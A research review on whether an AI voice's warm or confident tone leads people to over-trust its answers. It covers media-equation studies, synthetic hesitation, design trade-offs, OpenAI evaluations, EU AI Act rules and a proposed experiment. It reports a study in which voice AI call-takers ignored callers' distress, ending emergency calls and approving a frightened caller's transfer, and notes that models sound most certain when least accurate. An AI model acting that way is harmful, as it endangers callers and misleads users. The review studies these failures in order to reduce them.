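Research on human voices predicts fairly well which emotions people will hear in a machine's voice. It also suggests that a pleasant tone affects how people rate a speaker more than how they behave, and most of the evidence so far supports this for machines. But it is a poor guide to how much a machine's tone indicates about the reliability of its answers. A person's tone depends partly on what they feel and how sure they are, while a developer can give a machine any tone, regardless of how good its answers are.

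### The media equation

The main argument for applying findings about human voices to machines is the "media equation", which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass set out in 1996. They argued that people automatically respond to computers much as they respond to other people, even though they know the difference. Nass's group called its research on this idea "computers are social actors", or CASA.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, explain that the theory applies only if a machine gives enough social cues and seems to be the source of a message rather than a channel for it. A voice assistant gives plenty of cues, but a traveller who thinks of it as reading out the railway's timetable may treat it as a channel, and then its tone should matter less.

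Reeves and Nass thought the cause was evolutionary, because the human brain has no inborn mechanism for telling a machine's social behaviour from a person's. A rival explanation is stimulus generalisation, in which people respond to something new as they have learned to respond to similar things. The information systems researcher Anuschka Schmitt applies this to voices in LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025). When a machine sounds human, people fall into the habits of human conversation, even if they know it is a machine. Unlike an evolved reflex, a learned habit should weaken with experience if machine voices turn out to mean something different from human ones.

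Nass's usual method, as Schechtman et al. describe it, was to take a well-established finding about people, replace one of the people with a computer and run the experiment again. One of the first such experiments, from 1994, was about politeness. People rate an interviewer's performance more favourably when the interviewer asks about it than when somebody else does. Students worked with a computer that taught them facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Ten of them then rated the computer on the same machine, giving it an average of 5.6, and another ten rated it on an identical machine in another room, giving it 4.5. The computer had no voice and never referred to itself as "I", so the students seem to have been polite to a machine with very few human features.

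### Replications and replies

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands. This time the average was 5.7 on both machines. The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, a very large effect from only 20 people. The replication rules out an effect close to that size, but it could have missed one of about a third of a standard deviation.

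Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. The supporting examples are not entirely convincing, since robots count as new in a 2016 study that found a social response and as familiar in a 2021 study that did not. Heyselaar also mentions that people may now assume computers share information over the internet, and so be polite on both machines. The averages fit this suggestion, since ratings on the second machine were 1.2 points higher than in 1994, while ratings on the first hardly differed. But the two groups of students were on different continents and almost 30 years apart, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

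An experiment with a silent desktop computer is also a weak test of how people treat voices. In *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, Schneider (2022) ran a similar experiment with an Amazon Echo speaker and 100 students in Germany. The device asked them 25 questions about university life, then either thanked them, apologised for a problem with their answers, or blamed them for the problem. The students rated the device by speaking to it and then rated it again on a separate computer.

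Participants rated the assistant about 0.4 points friendlier on a seven-point scale when they spoke to it than when they typed to it on a computer. Their ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. Everyone spoke first and typed second, so the order, or the switch from speaking to typing, might explain the difference in friendliness. Competence matters more for over-trust, because a traveller can call an assistant friendly and still doubt the train times it gives.

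Other replications have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an online record of replications of a later version of the politeness experiment, lists one attempt, which used robots and failed to reproduce the result. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* partly replicated an earlier finding that a conversational writing style makes a chatbot seem more socially present, but found generally smaller effects.

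Supporters of the theory have responded by revising it. Gambino and colleagues argue that people still act without thinking, but have developed separate habits for dealing with machines. For example, someone who would say "please" to a shop assistant might give a smart speaker blunt orders. Lombard and Xu want researchers to pay more attention to the quality of social cues, differences between users and the setting.

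These revisions make the theory more plausible but less useful for prediction. If people may respond to a voice either as they would to a person or as they would to a machine, the theory fits both a warm voice that raises trust and one that does not. Researchers would need to say in advance which habits a particular voice will bring out.

*Social robots as depictions of social agents* calls the media equation useful but incomplete, and proposes that people see a social robot as a depiction of a social being. On this view, people may respond to a machine's emotion as they do to an actor's. A theatregoer can be moved by a character's fear without trying to help. Similarly, someone might enjoy an assistant's warmth, and even rate the assistant as trustworthy, without relying on it more.

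### Do people trust machines as much as people?

The largest comparison is *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025). It combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a machine or a human who performed equally well. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations; negative numbers mean the machine scored lower.

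| Response | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust ratings | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Helping and sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

People relied on machines about as much as on humans, even though they liked the machines less and thought them less competent. The data on trust shown in behaviour were about 13 times as likely if people trusted machines and humans equally as if they did not. The evidence from trust ratings is weaker and does not rule out slightly lower ratings for machines.

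This only partly supports the media equation, because people can trust humans and machines equally on average but respond differently to their tone. Suppose people follow a human adviser 60% of the time when the voice is flat and 70% when it is warm, and a machine 65% of the time in either tone. The average is 65% for both, but tone affects only trust in the human. To find out whether the effect of tone carries over to machines, researchers have to vary both the tone and the type of speaker, as Fan and Liu did with their labels.

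The averages also conceal large differences between studies, so people may trust machines more than humans in some situations and less in others.

### When tone stops being evidence

The case against applying human findings to machines starts from the reason people pay attention to tone at all. A person's tone is partly an involuntary effect of stress and mental effort. People can fake these effects, but not always well, so tone gives listeners some information about what a speaker feels or knows. Bayes' rule shows how much a confident tone should change a listener's mind:

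odds after hearing the tone = odds before × P(tone if right) / P(tone if wrong)

If a developer has told an assistant to sound confident all the time, it is as likely to sound confident when it is wrong as when it is right. The ratio of those two probabilities is then 1, so the tone should not change the listener's estimate of whether the assistant is right.

Suppose the assistant is right 70% of the time, or odds of 2.33 to 1. A listener who applied the ratio of 1.10 from the eyewitness experiment would raise the odds to 2.57, or 72%, and over-trust the assistant by two percentage points. A listener who believes that speakers are three times as likely to sound confident when they are right would raise the odds to 7, or 87.5%. Applying a realistic view of human voices to machines therefore does little harm, but people who already put too much faith in a confident voice would over-trust the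 assistant much more.

A machine's tone may be informative. A speech model trained on human recordings might hesitate more over doubtful answers, as people do. But listeners can't assume this, because the developer may have chosen a tone that hides any hesitation.

People may also learn to ignore tone that carries no information. The Wikipedia article *Computers are social actors* describes research in which a computer's displays of emotion had little influence on people's decisions in a negotiation when the displays added nothing useful. In a trust game, people preferred computer partners whose displays matched their actions. Players of such games can compare a partner's displays with its actions, which a traveller who asks a single question about a train can't do.

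### Voice systems that ignore the caller's tone

A warm voice may also mislead people about how well a machine is listening. When a person gently says "you sound upset", they have evidently noticed something and will probably take it into account. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested whether the same is true of four live voice systems, one from OpenAI, one from Google and two from Alibaba.

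Each system played a call-taker in three scenarios in which the caller's tone contradicted the words. The researchers ran each scenario five times per system, and each row of the table covers 20 calls.

| Call | Caller's words | Caller's tone | Expected response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency service rings back | Everything is fine | Crying | Get someone to check on the caller | Ended the call in 20 of 20 |
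| Bank checks an $8,400 transfer | I authorised it | Frightened | Refer the case to staff | Approved the transfer in 19 of 20 |
| Charity seeks volunteers | Sign me up | Sarcastic | Do not enrol the caller | Enrolled the caller in 20 of 20 |

Three of the systems could identify the emotion. When the researchers asked whether the speaker in the opening clips sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, these systems said yes far more often for the emotional versions than for calm or sincere versions of the same words. One of the Alibaba systems got every clip right, but in the calls it made the same decisions as the others. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) describes how the systems behaved, although most of them had detected more than a transcript would contain.

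Bartelds and colleagues then instructed the systems to listen to the caller's tone and not to rely on words alone if the caller sounded distressed. In the emergency scenario, the systems mentioned the caller's distress more often but still ended 19 of the 20 calls. A similar instruction worked better in the bank scenario, where the systems referred 15 of the 20 frightened callers to staff and still approved most of the calm ones.

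The callers' voices conveyed sadness, fear or sarcasm that nobody had felt. The researchers generated them with ElevenLabs software and set the emotion with a written direction such as "crying". Five listeners who did not know the intended emotions identified the right one every time.

The study is limited as evidence about over-trust because the researchers did not measure how much callers trusted the systems. They also used a single opening line for each scenario and took the expected responses partly from professional guidance, without testing what human call-takers would do. People may already assume that a machine pays attention only to their words, in which case a sympathetic voice would mislead them less. The paper appeared in June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT‑Live, so it does not show how that system would respond.

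### Testing the prediction link by link

An emotional voice can cause over-reliance in the way research on human voices suggests only if the machine produces the tone, listeners recognise it, and it raises their trust. The extra trust must then change what listeners do, including when the machine is wrong. The human findings apply better to some of these steps than to others.

| Link | Human voices | Machine voices | Do the human findings carry over? |
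|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the tone | Feeling and certainty affect the voice | Developers can set the tone separately from the answer | Mostly not |
| Recognising it | Usually right | Usually right, with more mistakes | Largely |
| Raising trust | Pleasant and confident voices get higher ratings | Mixed results, some of them negative | Partly |
| Changing behaviour | Small or undetectable effects of cheerfulness | Usually undetectable, with one large exception | Roughly |
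| Doing so when the speaker is wrong | Listeners accept many false statements | No direct test of tone with both right and wrong answers | Unknown |

The remaining gap in emotion recognition between human and synthetic voices seems to be one of degree. Xu and colleagues found that listeners could still identify emotions in AI-converted voices, but more slowly and less accurately than in human voices.

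Tone may matter more for trust than whether the voice is human. *Voice and Choice*, a study of virtual health assistants, describes an experiment in which people trusted a human voice and a similarly expressive text-to-speech voice about equally. In another experiment, people trusted the synthetic voices less, but those voices also differed from the human ones in pitch by 79%. This suggests that some of the apparent distrust of machine voices is a reaction to how they sound.

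The small effects on behaviour do not show that the media equation fails. Knight's cheerful human voice did not measurably change investments either, so when a cheerful machine fails to change people's decisions, they may be treating it exactly as they would treat a person. Other features of a machine's voice can affect behaviour. In another of Schneider's experiments, with 121 people, how much participants went along with a smart speaker depended on whether its voice was male or female and on their own gender.

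The most reasonable prediction is that tone will make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, as warm wording seems to do. A tone that is the same for right and wrong answers doesn't help people tell them apart.

### A rough estimate

An invented example shows how quickly an effect can shrink over several links. Suppose an emotional tone raises trust by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale among listeners who recognise it, and about 73% of listeners do. Suppose also that each extra point of trust leads people to follow four more pieces of advice in every 100. The average gain is then

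0.73 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.46

or about 1.5 extra pieces of advice per 100. If people otherwise followed half the advice, an experiment would need about 18,000 independent decisions for each voice to have an 80% chance of detecting this, far more than any of the experiments on emotional voices recorded.

The effect of tone could still matter in practice. If an assistant gives ten million answers a day, 10% of which are wrong, and tone affects acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, people would accept about 14,600 more wrong answers every day.

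The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions:

| Assumption | Extra advice followed per 100 |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 |
| Some of the 73% only guessed the emotion, so 66% really recognised it | 1.3 |
| Tone also works on people who can't name it | 2.0 |
| People who mishear the tone trust the machine 0.5 points less | 0.9 |
| Only half of the link between trust and behaviour is causal | 0.7 |
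| Half of the listeners account for the whole effect | 2.9 |

The third row is a real possibility, because Duville's listeners still got a general impression from unnatural voices, and that impression might be enough to affect trust.

The last row shows a problem with multiplying averages. Suppose tone raises trust by a full point in half of the listeners and not at all in the others. Suppose also that for each point of trust, the responsive half follow eight more pieces of advice per 100 and the others follow no more. The averages are still 0.5 and 4, but the true gain is 0.5 × 0.73 × 1 × 8, or 2.9, twice the original estimate. Researchers who measure each link in a different group of people can't detect that the same listeners respond more strongly at both.

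The calculation also assumes that tone influences behaviour only through trust. In the Mandarin experiment on manipulation, tone may instead have influenced choices by making one option stand out.

### What changes the prediction

Knowing that a voice belongs to an AI could weaken the effect of its tone, depending on how the tone works. Zhou and colleagues describe a theory in which people's deliberate social responses are weaker when they believe they are dealing with a machine, while their automatic reactions stay the same. If the theory is right, a tone that works by improving the listener's mood should keep its effect when listeners know the voice is an AI's, but one that works by suggesting good intentions may not, because people may doubt that a machine has intentions.

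The label lowered trust considerably in Fan and Liu's experiment, whereas Zhou and colleagues found little difference between humans and machines on average. One reason may be that Fan and Liu's participants only imagined the situations. In the studies Zhou and colleagues reviewed, machines scored 0.71 standard deviations lower than humans on qualities such as empathy and rapport when people imagined the interaction, but about the same when it took place. Zhou and colleagues did not report this pattern for trust, so the explanation is tentative.

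The task matters too. *EmojiVoice* (2025) tested three robot voices for storytelling, and listeners preferred the most expressive one. One listener said "you can never be too expressive in storytelling", but few people would say the same about announcing train times. The listener's own mood may also matter. Gambino and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which people drove better in a simulator when the emotion in the car's voice matched their own, so a cheerful voice might help a cheerful driver but distract an upset one.

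Culture affects the prediction partly by changing how often listeners recognize an emotion. Juslin and Laukka's recognition figure for happiness heard across cultures is 42%. Using it instead of 73% in the invented calculation would reduce the gain from about 1.5 to 0.8. People in different cultures may also disagree about whether an assistant should sound cheerful, which the calculation leaves out.

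Little of the evidence concerns older people. The average age was 21 in Schneider's politeness experiment, 23 in Heyselaar's and 29 across the studies that Zhou and colleagues combined. Zhou and colleagues found no personal characteristic that reliably changed how people responded to machines compared with humans, but they had limited ability to detect an effect of age because so many participants were young. Schmitt points out that hearing ability and familiarity with technology affect how people perceive a voice, and both often change with age.

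Repeated use could weaken the effect of tone as its novelty wears off. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable each time. In Schneider's experiment, however, people who had used voice assistants before gave the device similar ratings to those who had not.

Studies of older machines may also be a poor guide to newer ones. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the early CASA experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules and remembered nothing. A modern assistant that someone has used for months may remember their plans and ask how a trip went. Its warm tone might then seem more sincere than it did on the first day, even if its answers are no more accurate.

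## How can a voice be designed and tested so that trust matches reliability?

The most direct remedy for over-trust is a voice that sounds only as confident as the answer is reliable. An assistant that hesitated over a doubtful train time would give the traveller a reason to check that answer without making them doubt the others. Engineers can already synthesise hesitation that listeners recognise. But language models are poor at identifying which of their answers are doubtful, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether synthetic hesitation makes people follow fewer wrong answers.

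### Making a voice sound unsure

People who are unsure tend to speak slowly, pause more and say "uh", and *From Delays to Densities* (2024) notes that their pitch is more likely to rise at the end of a sentence. Wollermann and Lasarcyk (2007) built several of these cues into a synthetic voice. Listeners heard the intended degrees of uncertainty, and the cues barely reduced intelligibility.

Developers train most synthetic voices on recordings of people reading aloud, who rarely hesitate. Székely, Mendelson and Gustafson (2017), in *Synthesising Uncertainty*, built a voice entirely from spontaneous conversation. Speaking with less vocal effort, adding fillers such as "uh" and drawing out small words all made it sound less certain.

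In *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) trained a speech model on 25 unscripted monologues by an Irish man. They labelled each stretch of speech with its average pitch and its speed in syllables per second, so the model learned how the speaker sounded at different pitches and speeds. To make a new sentence sound hesitant, they added "uh" to the text, lowered the speed and raised the pitch.

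Thirty-four listeners rated 216 versions of eight sentences on a scale from "very hesitant" to "very confident". Fillers had by far the largest effect, especially in the middle of a sentence ("the more uh, accurate version"). Slower speech and higher pitch also made the voice sound less confident. The model had no separate control for a final rise in pitch, so only some sentences ended with one.

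### Do people rely less on a hesitant voice?

Listeners notice synthetic hesitation, but they don't always take it as a sign that the speaker is wrong. Kirkland and Edlund (2026), in *Setting the Stage for Disfluency*, asked people which of two speakers, one fluent and one hesitant, had answered a trivia question correctly. The task had three scenarios that gave different information about the speakers, and listeners preferred the fluent answers in only one.

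The effect of hesitation also depends on what listeners think caused it. In *Pardon my disfluency* (Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely, 2023), 32 people rated a synthetic lecturer's competence. The fluent version scored 5.69 out of 7, and a version with eight awkward repetitions scored 3.38. When the voice first apologised for being nervous, the fluent version scored 5.13 and the version with repetitions scored 4.81. Hesitation can therefore warn people about an answer only if they take it as doubt about that answer.

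Hesitation might increase over-trust. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 56 people and a speech agent take turns describing pictures. Ratings of the agent's competence and dependability fell during the task if it spoke fluently, but held steady if it began its descriptions with "uh" or "um". The hesitations didn't mark mistakes, and participants never learned whether they had picked the picture it described. A developer who added hesitation only to make an assistant sound human might therefore make it seem more dependable without making it so.

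A silent delay is a weaker signal than a filler. In a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) played spoken answers to 34 people after a delay of 0.4 or 6 seconds. They tended to believe answers more after the short delay, but the predicted interaction between delay and question difficulty was not significant. They also believed 68.2% of the answers despite knowing that half were wrong, which means they believed at least 36% of the wrong answers, even if they believed every right one.

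Experiments with written hedges have had mixed results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. In another experiment, 404 people answered medical questions with an AI search tool, and phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made them agree with the tool less and answer more accurately. Spoken hesitation could also improve accuracy, or it could only make people accept fewer answers.

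Listeners can also misunderstand a hesitant voice. PolyU's *Journal Paper Published* describes an experiment in which 63 people watched a robot reply to requests and were more likely to interpret its hesitant replies as refusals. Other listeners may miss the hesitation. In *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues (2024) found that both groups could hear different levels of uncertainty in a synthetic voice, but the autistic group heard somewhat less of it when the researchers pooled the ratings. The warning would be easier to catch if the system also said "I'm not certain".

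### When should the assistant hesitate?

Suppose hesitation halves the chance that a listener follows an answer. In the hypothetical experiment with 100 answers, listeners to the neutral voice followed 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so they would follow 40% and 20% of the hesitant ones. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, and let following a wrong answer do k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Hesitating then reduces the expected harm if

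0.2kp > 0.4(1 − p), which means p / (1 − p) > 2/k

If the two errors are equally bad (k = 1), the assistant should hesitate only over answers that are more than 67% likely to be wrong. If k = 5, the threshold falls to 29%.

The table shows what happens if the assistant hesitates over 30 of its 100 answers:

| Answers it hesitates over | Wrong answers followed (of 30) | Right answers followed (of 70) | Harm if k = 1 | Harm if k = 5 |
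|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 56.0 | 26.0 | 74.0 |
| 21 wrong, 9 right | 7.8 | 52.4 | 25.4 | 56.6 |
| 9 wrong, 21 right (random) | 10.2 | 47.6 | 32.6 | 73.4 |
| 3 wrong, 27 right | 11.4 | 45.2 | 36.2 | 81.8 |

A voice that hesitates mostly over wrong answers reduces harm by almost a quarter when mistakes are serious, but barely helps when they are minor. Random hesitation makes people reject many right answers and is at best harmless. Hesitating mostly over right answers does more harm than never hesitating.

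The last row describes a realistic danger. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that models working in English are less accurate when they express certainty. Training may be part of the cause. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones whether or not they are correct, and reward models built from these ratings tend to favour certainty over accuracy.

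*MetaFaith* (2025) tries to correct this with prompts. One instructs the model to use fillers such as "uh" or "I guess" only when they match its actual confidence. A voice reading out the reply would then hesitate where the reply was more likely to be wrong, provided the model's confidence was a good guide to accuracy.

Systems such as GPT‑Live add a difficulty because one model speaks the answer that another worked out. In OpenAI's example code for connecting GPT‑Live to its Codex coding agent, the agent sends back the text of its answer without an estimate of how likely it is to be right. A developer who wanted the voice to hesitate when an answer is doubtful would have to send such an estimate too.

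### Other designs and their costs

A neutral default voice doesn't require the model to detect its own mistakes. But Alexa users' satisfaction with more varied prosody suggests that a neutral voice is less enjoyable, and people who can't read a screen would have to listen to it all day. It also wouldn't make people sceptical. Listeners in Jiang and Pell's experiment found neutral voices believable, so a neutral voice would remove any persuasive effect of warmth but not the over-trust that exists without warmth.

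Developers could instead match the tone to the task, using a lively voice for stories and a plain one for information about medicines. Participants in the Mandarin experiment on manipulation would probably approve, since several thought enthusiasm was unsuitable for factual information. But a conversation can move from joking to discussing a dosage within one sentence, and the assistant would have to detect the change. A serious voice can also sound authoritative, and the authoritative voice in the Mandarin experiment had the largest effect on people's choices.

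Spoken reminders that the speaker is an AI would probably lower trust, as the label did in Fan and Liu's study, but they would lower it for right and wrong answers alike. Repeating what users already know would mostly waste their time, and someone who depends on speech for access couldn't skip the reminder as a reader could.

A prompt to check an answer is more useful because it tells people what to do, but it can still backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways to display uncertainty in written AI answers. Showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more. Showing it for the relationships stated in an answer made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

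Prompts after every answer would soon become tiresome, so an assistant could save them for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as when the last train before a flight leaves. It would need to recognise these questions, which is often easier than recognising its own errors. It could also show its source on screen. OpenAI says GPT‑Live can already show visual cards during a conversation, although these don't help drivers or blind users.

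Until models can estimate their own accuracy better, selective prompts in an ordinary, moderately expressive voice look like the best choice. Most correct answers get no prompt, and users don't have to interpret an "uh".

### What OpenAI measures

In its 2024 system card for GPT‑4o, OpenAI warned about emotional reliance as well as miscalibrated trust. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024) reports that the card described early testers whose language "might indicate forming connections with the model".

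The emotional-reliance scores in the 2026 GPT‑Live card cover only part of this concern. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* defines the test as checking whether a model's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The test doesn't cover whether users believe wrong answers.

OpenAI tested GPT‑Live on prompts that its previous voice models had handled badly, so the scores don't show how often failures occur in normal use. Its testers also probed the model for emotional reliance, scams and manipulation. The company plans to monitor emotional reliance after launch, which could reveal patterns that short tests miss.

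Other OpenAI evaluations measure whether the assistant does its job. The benchmarks for developers cover customer-service tasks for airlines, shops, telecom companies and banks, as well as how the assistant times its replies and handles interruptions. OpenAI has published no figure for how often customers believe the assistant when it fails.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation and requires disclosure. The ban in Article 5(1)(a), as adopted in 2024, applies only if a system meets several conditions. It must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must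 cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* also stresses material distortion and significant harm.

An expressive voice alone would rarely meet this test. Users can hear that a voice is cheerful, and developers usually choose it to make conversation pleasant. The effects on behaviour in the experiments have mostly been small or undetectable, which doesn't clearly show that tone impairs informed decisions. The harm is also often minor, such as an hour lost by believing a wrong opening time.

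The ban could still cover some uses of tone. Freshfields reports that the European Commission's examples include background sound that influences people's behaviour by changing their mood, such as making them more anxious, and a chatbot that impersonates a relative with a synthetic voice. The Commission says incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. A lender that gave its assistant a frightened voice to rush people into ruinous loans would be much closer to breaching the ban than a timetable service with a cheerful voice.

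Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in the circumstances. Providers must disclose this clearly, no later than the first interaction. Under the Act's original timetable, the duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. It matters most for phone calls, where a caller may mistake a synthetic voice for a person. A single notice at the start of the call satisfies the duty, but it does not indicate which answers are wrong.

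### A test that developers could run

A developer could run a six-week experiment to find out whether a voice causes over-reliance. They would first collect 120 wrong and 280 right answers that an assistant actually gave, and check each one against an independent source. Real mistakes are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.

The same synthetic voice then reads every answer in three versions. One is neutral, one is warm, and one sounds hesitant whenever the assistant's estimate of its accuracy is low. The words stay the same, except for "uh" in the hesitant version. A separate group of listeners confirms that the differences are audible.

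Participants complete one session a week for six weeks and hear 20 answers in each, 6 wrong and 14 right. The tone changes every two weeks, in an order that varies between participants, so each person hears 12 wrong and 28 right answers in each tone. Keeping one tone for a whole session prevents a warm answer from standing out against neutral ones, and the second week with each tone shows whether the effect begins to fade.

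For every question, participants choose an answer, hear the assistant's, and then keep their choice, switch or pay a small fee to look the answer up. They earn money for correct final choices. The main measure is how often they settle on the assistant's answer when it is wrong. Questions the assistant gets right are used to test whether tone also changes under-reliance. Participants also fill in a trust questionnaire at the end of each session, which is used to check whether their ratings change along with their behaviour.

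Half the participants learn the correct answers after each session. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant's past helpfulness affected how persuasive it was only when people received such feedback.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For an assistant that gives a million wrong answers a day, a rise of five percentage points in over-reliance would mean 50,000 more mistakes believed, so five points is a reasonable target. The required number for comparing two tones is roughly

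n = s² / ((d / 2.8)² − t² / J)

Here d is the target effect and s is the standard deviation of each person's difference between the two tones. J is the number of wrong answers in the collection, and t is how much the effect of tone varies from one answer to another. If people follow about 40% of wrong answers, chance contributes 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 12, or 0.04, to s². If we assume that the true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, that adds 0.01, so s² is 0.05. The table uses this value and an assumed t of 10 points.

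| Smallest effect to detect | Wrong answers in the collection | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 | 42 |
| 5 points | 120 | 213 |
| 5 points | 36 | 1,217 |
| 3 points | 120 | 1,590 |
| 1.5 points | 120 | No number is enough |

The developer should therefore recruit about 270 people, to allow for a fifth dropping out. The comparison between people with and without feedback would be much less precise, and could detect only differences of about nine points or more in the effect of tone.

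Using too few questions is as serious a problem as using too few people. With only 36 wrong answers, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. *The Decision to Verify* used six questions, and in its statistical model, the variance between questions was more than three times the variance between people when the chatbot was wrong. To detect an effect as small as the 1.5 points in the earlier rough estimate, a study would need more than 348 wrong answers, no matter how many people took part.
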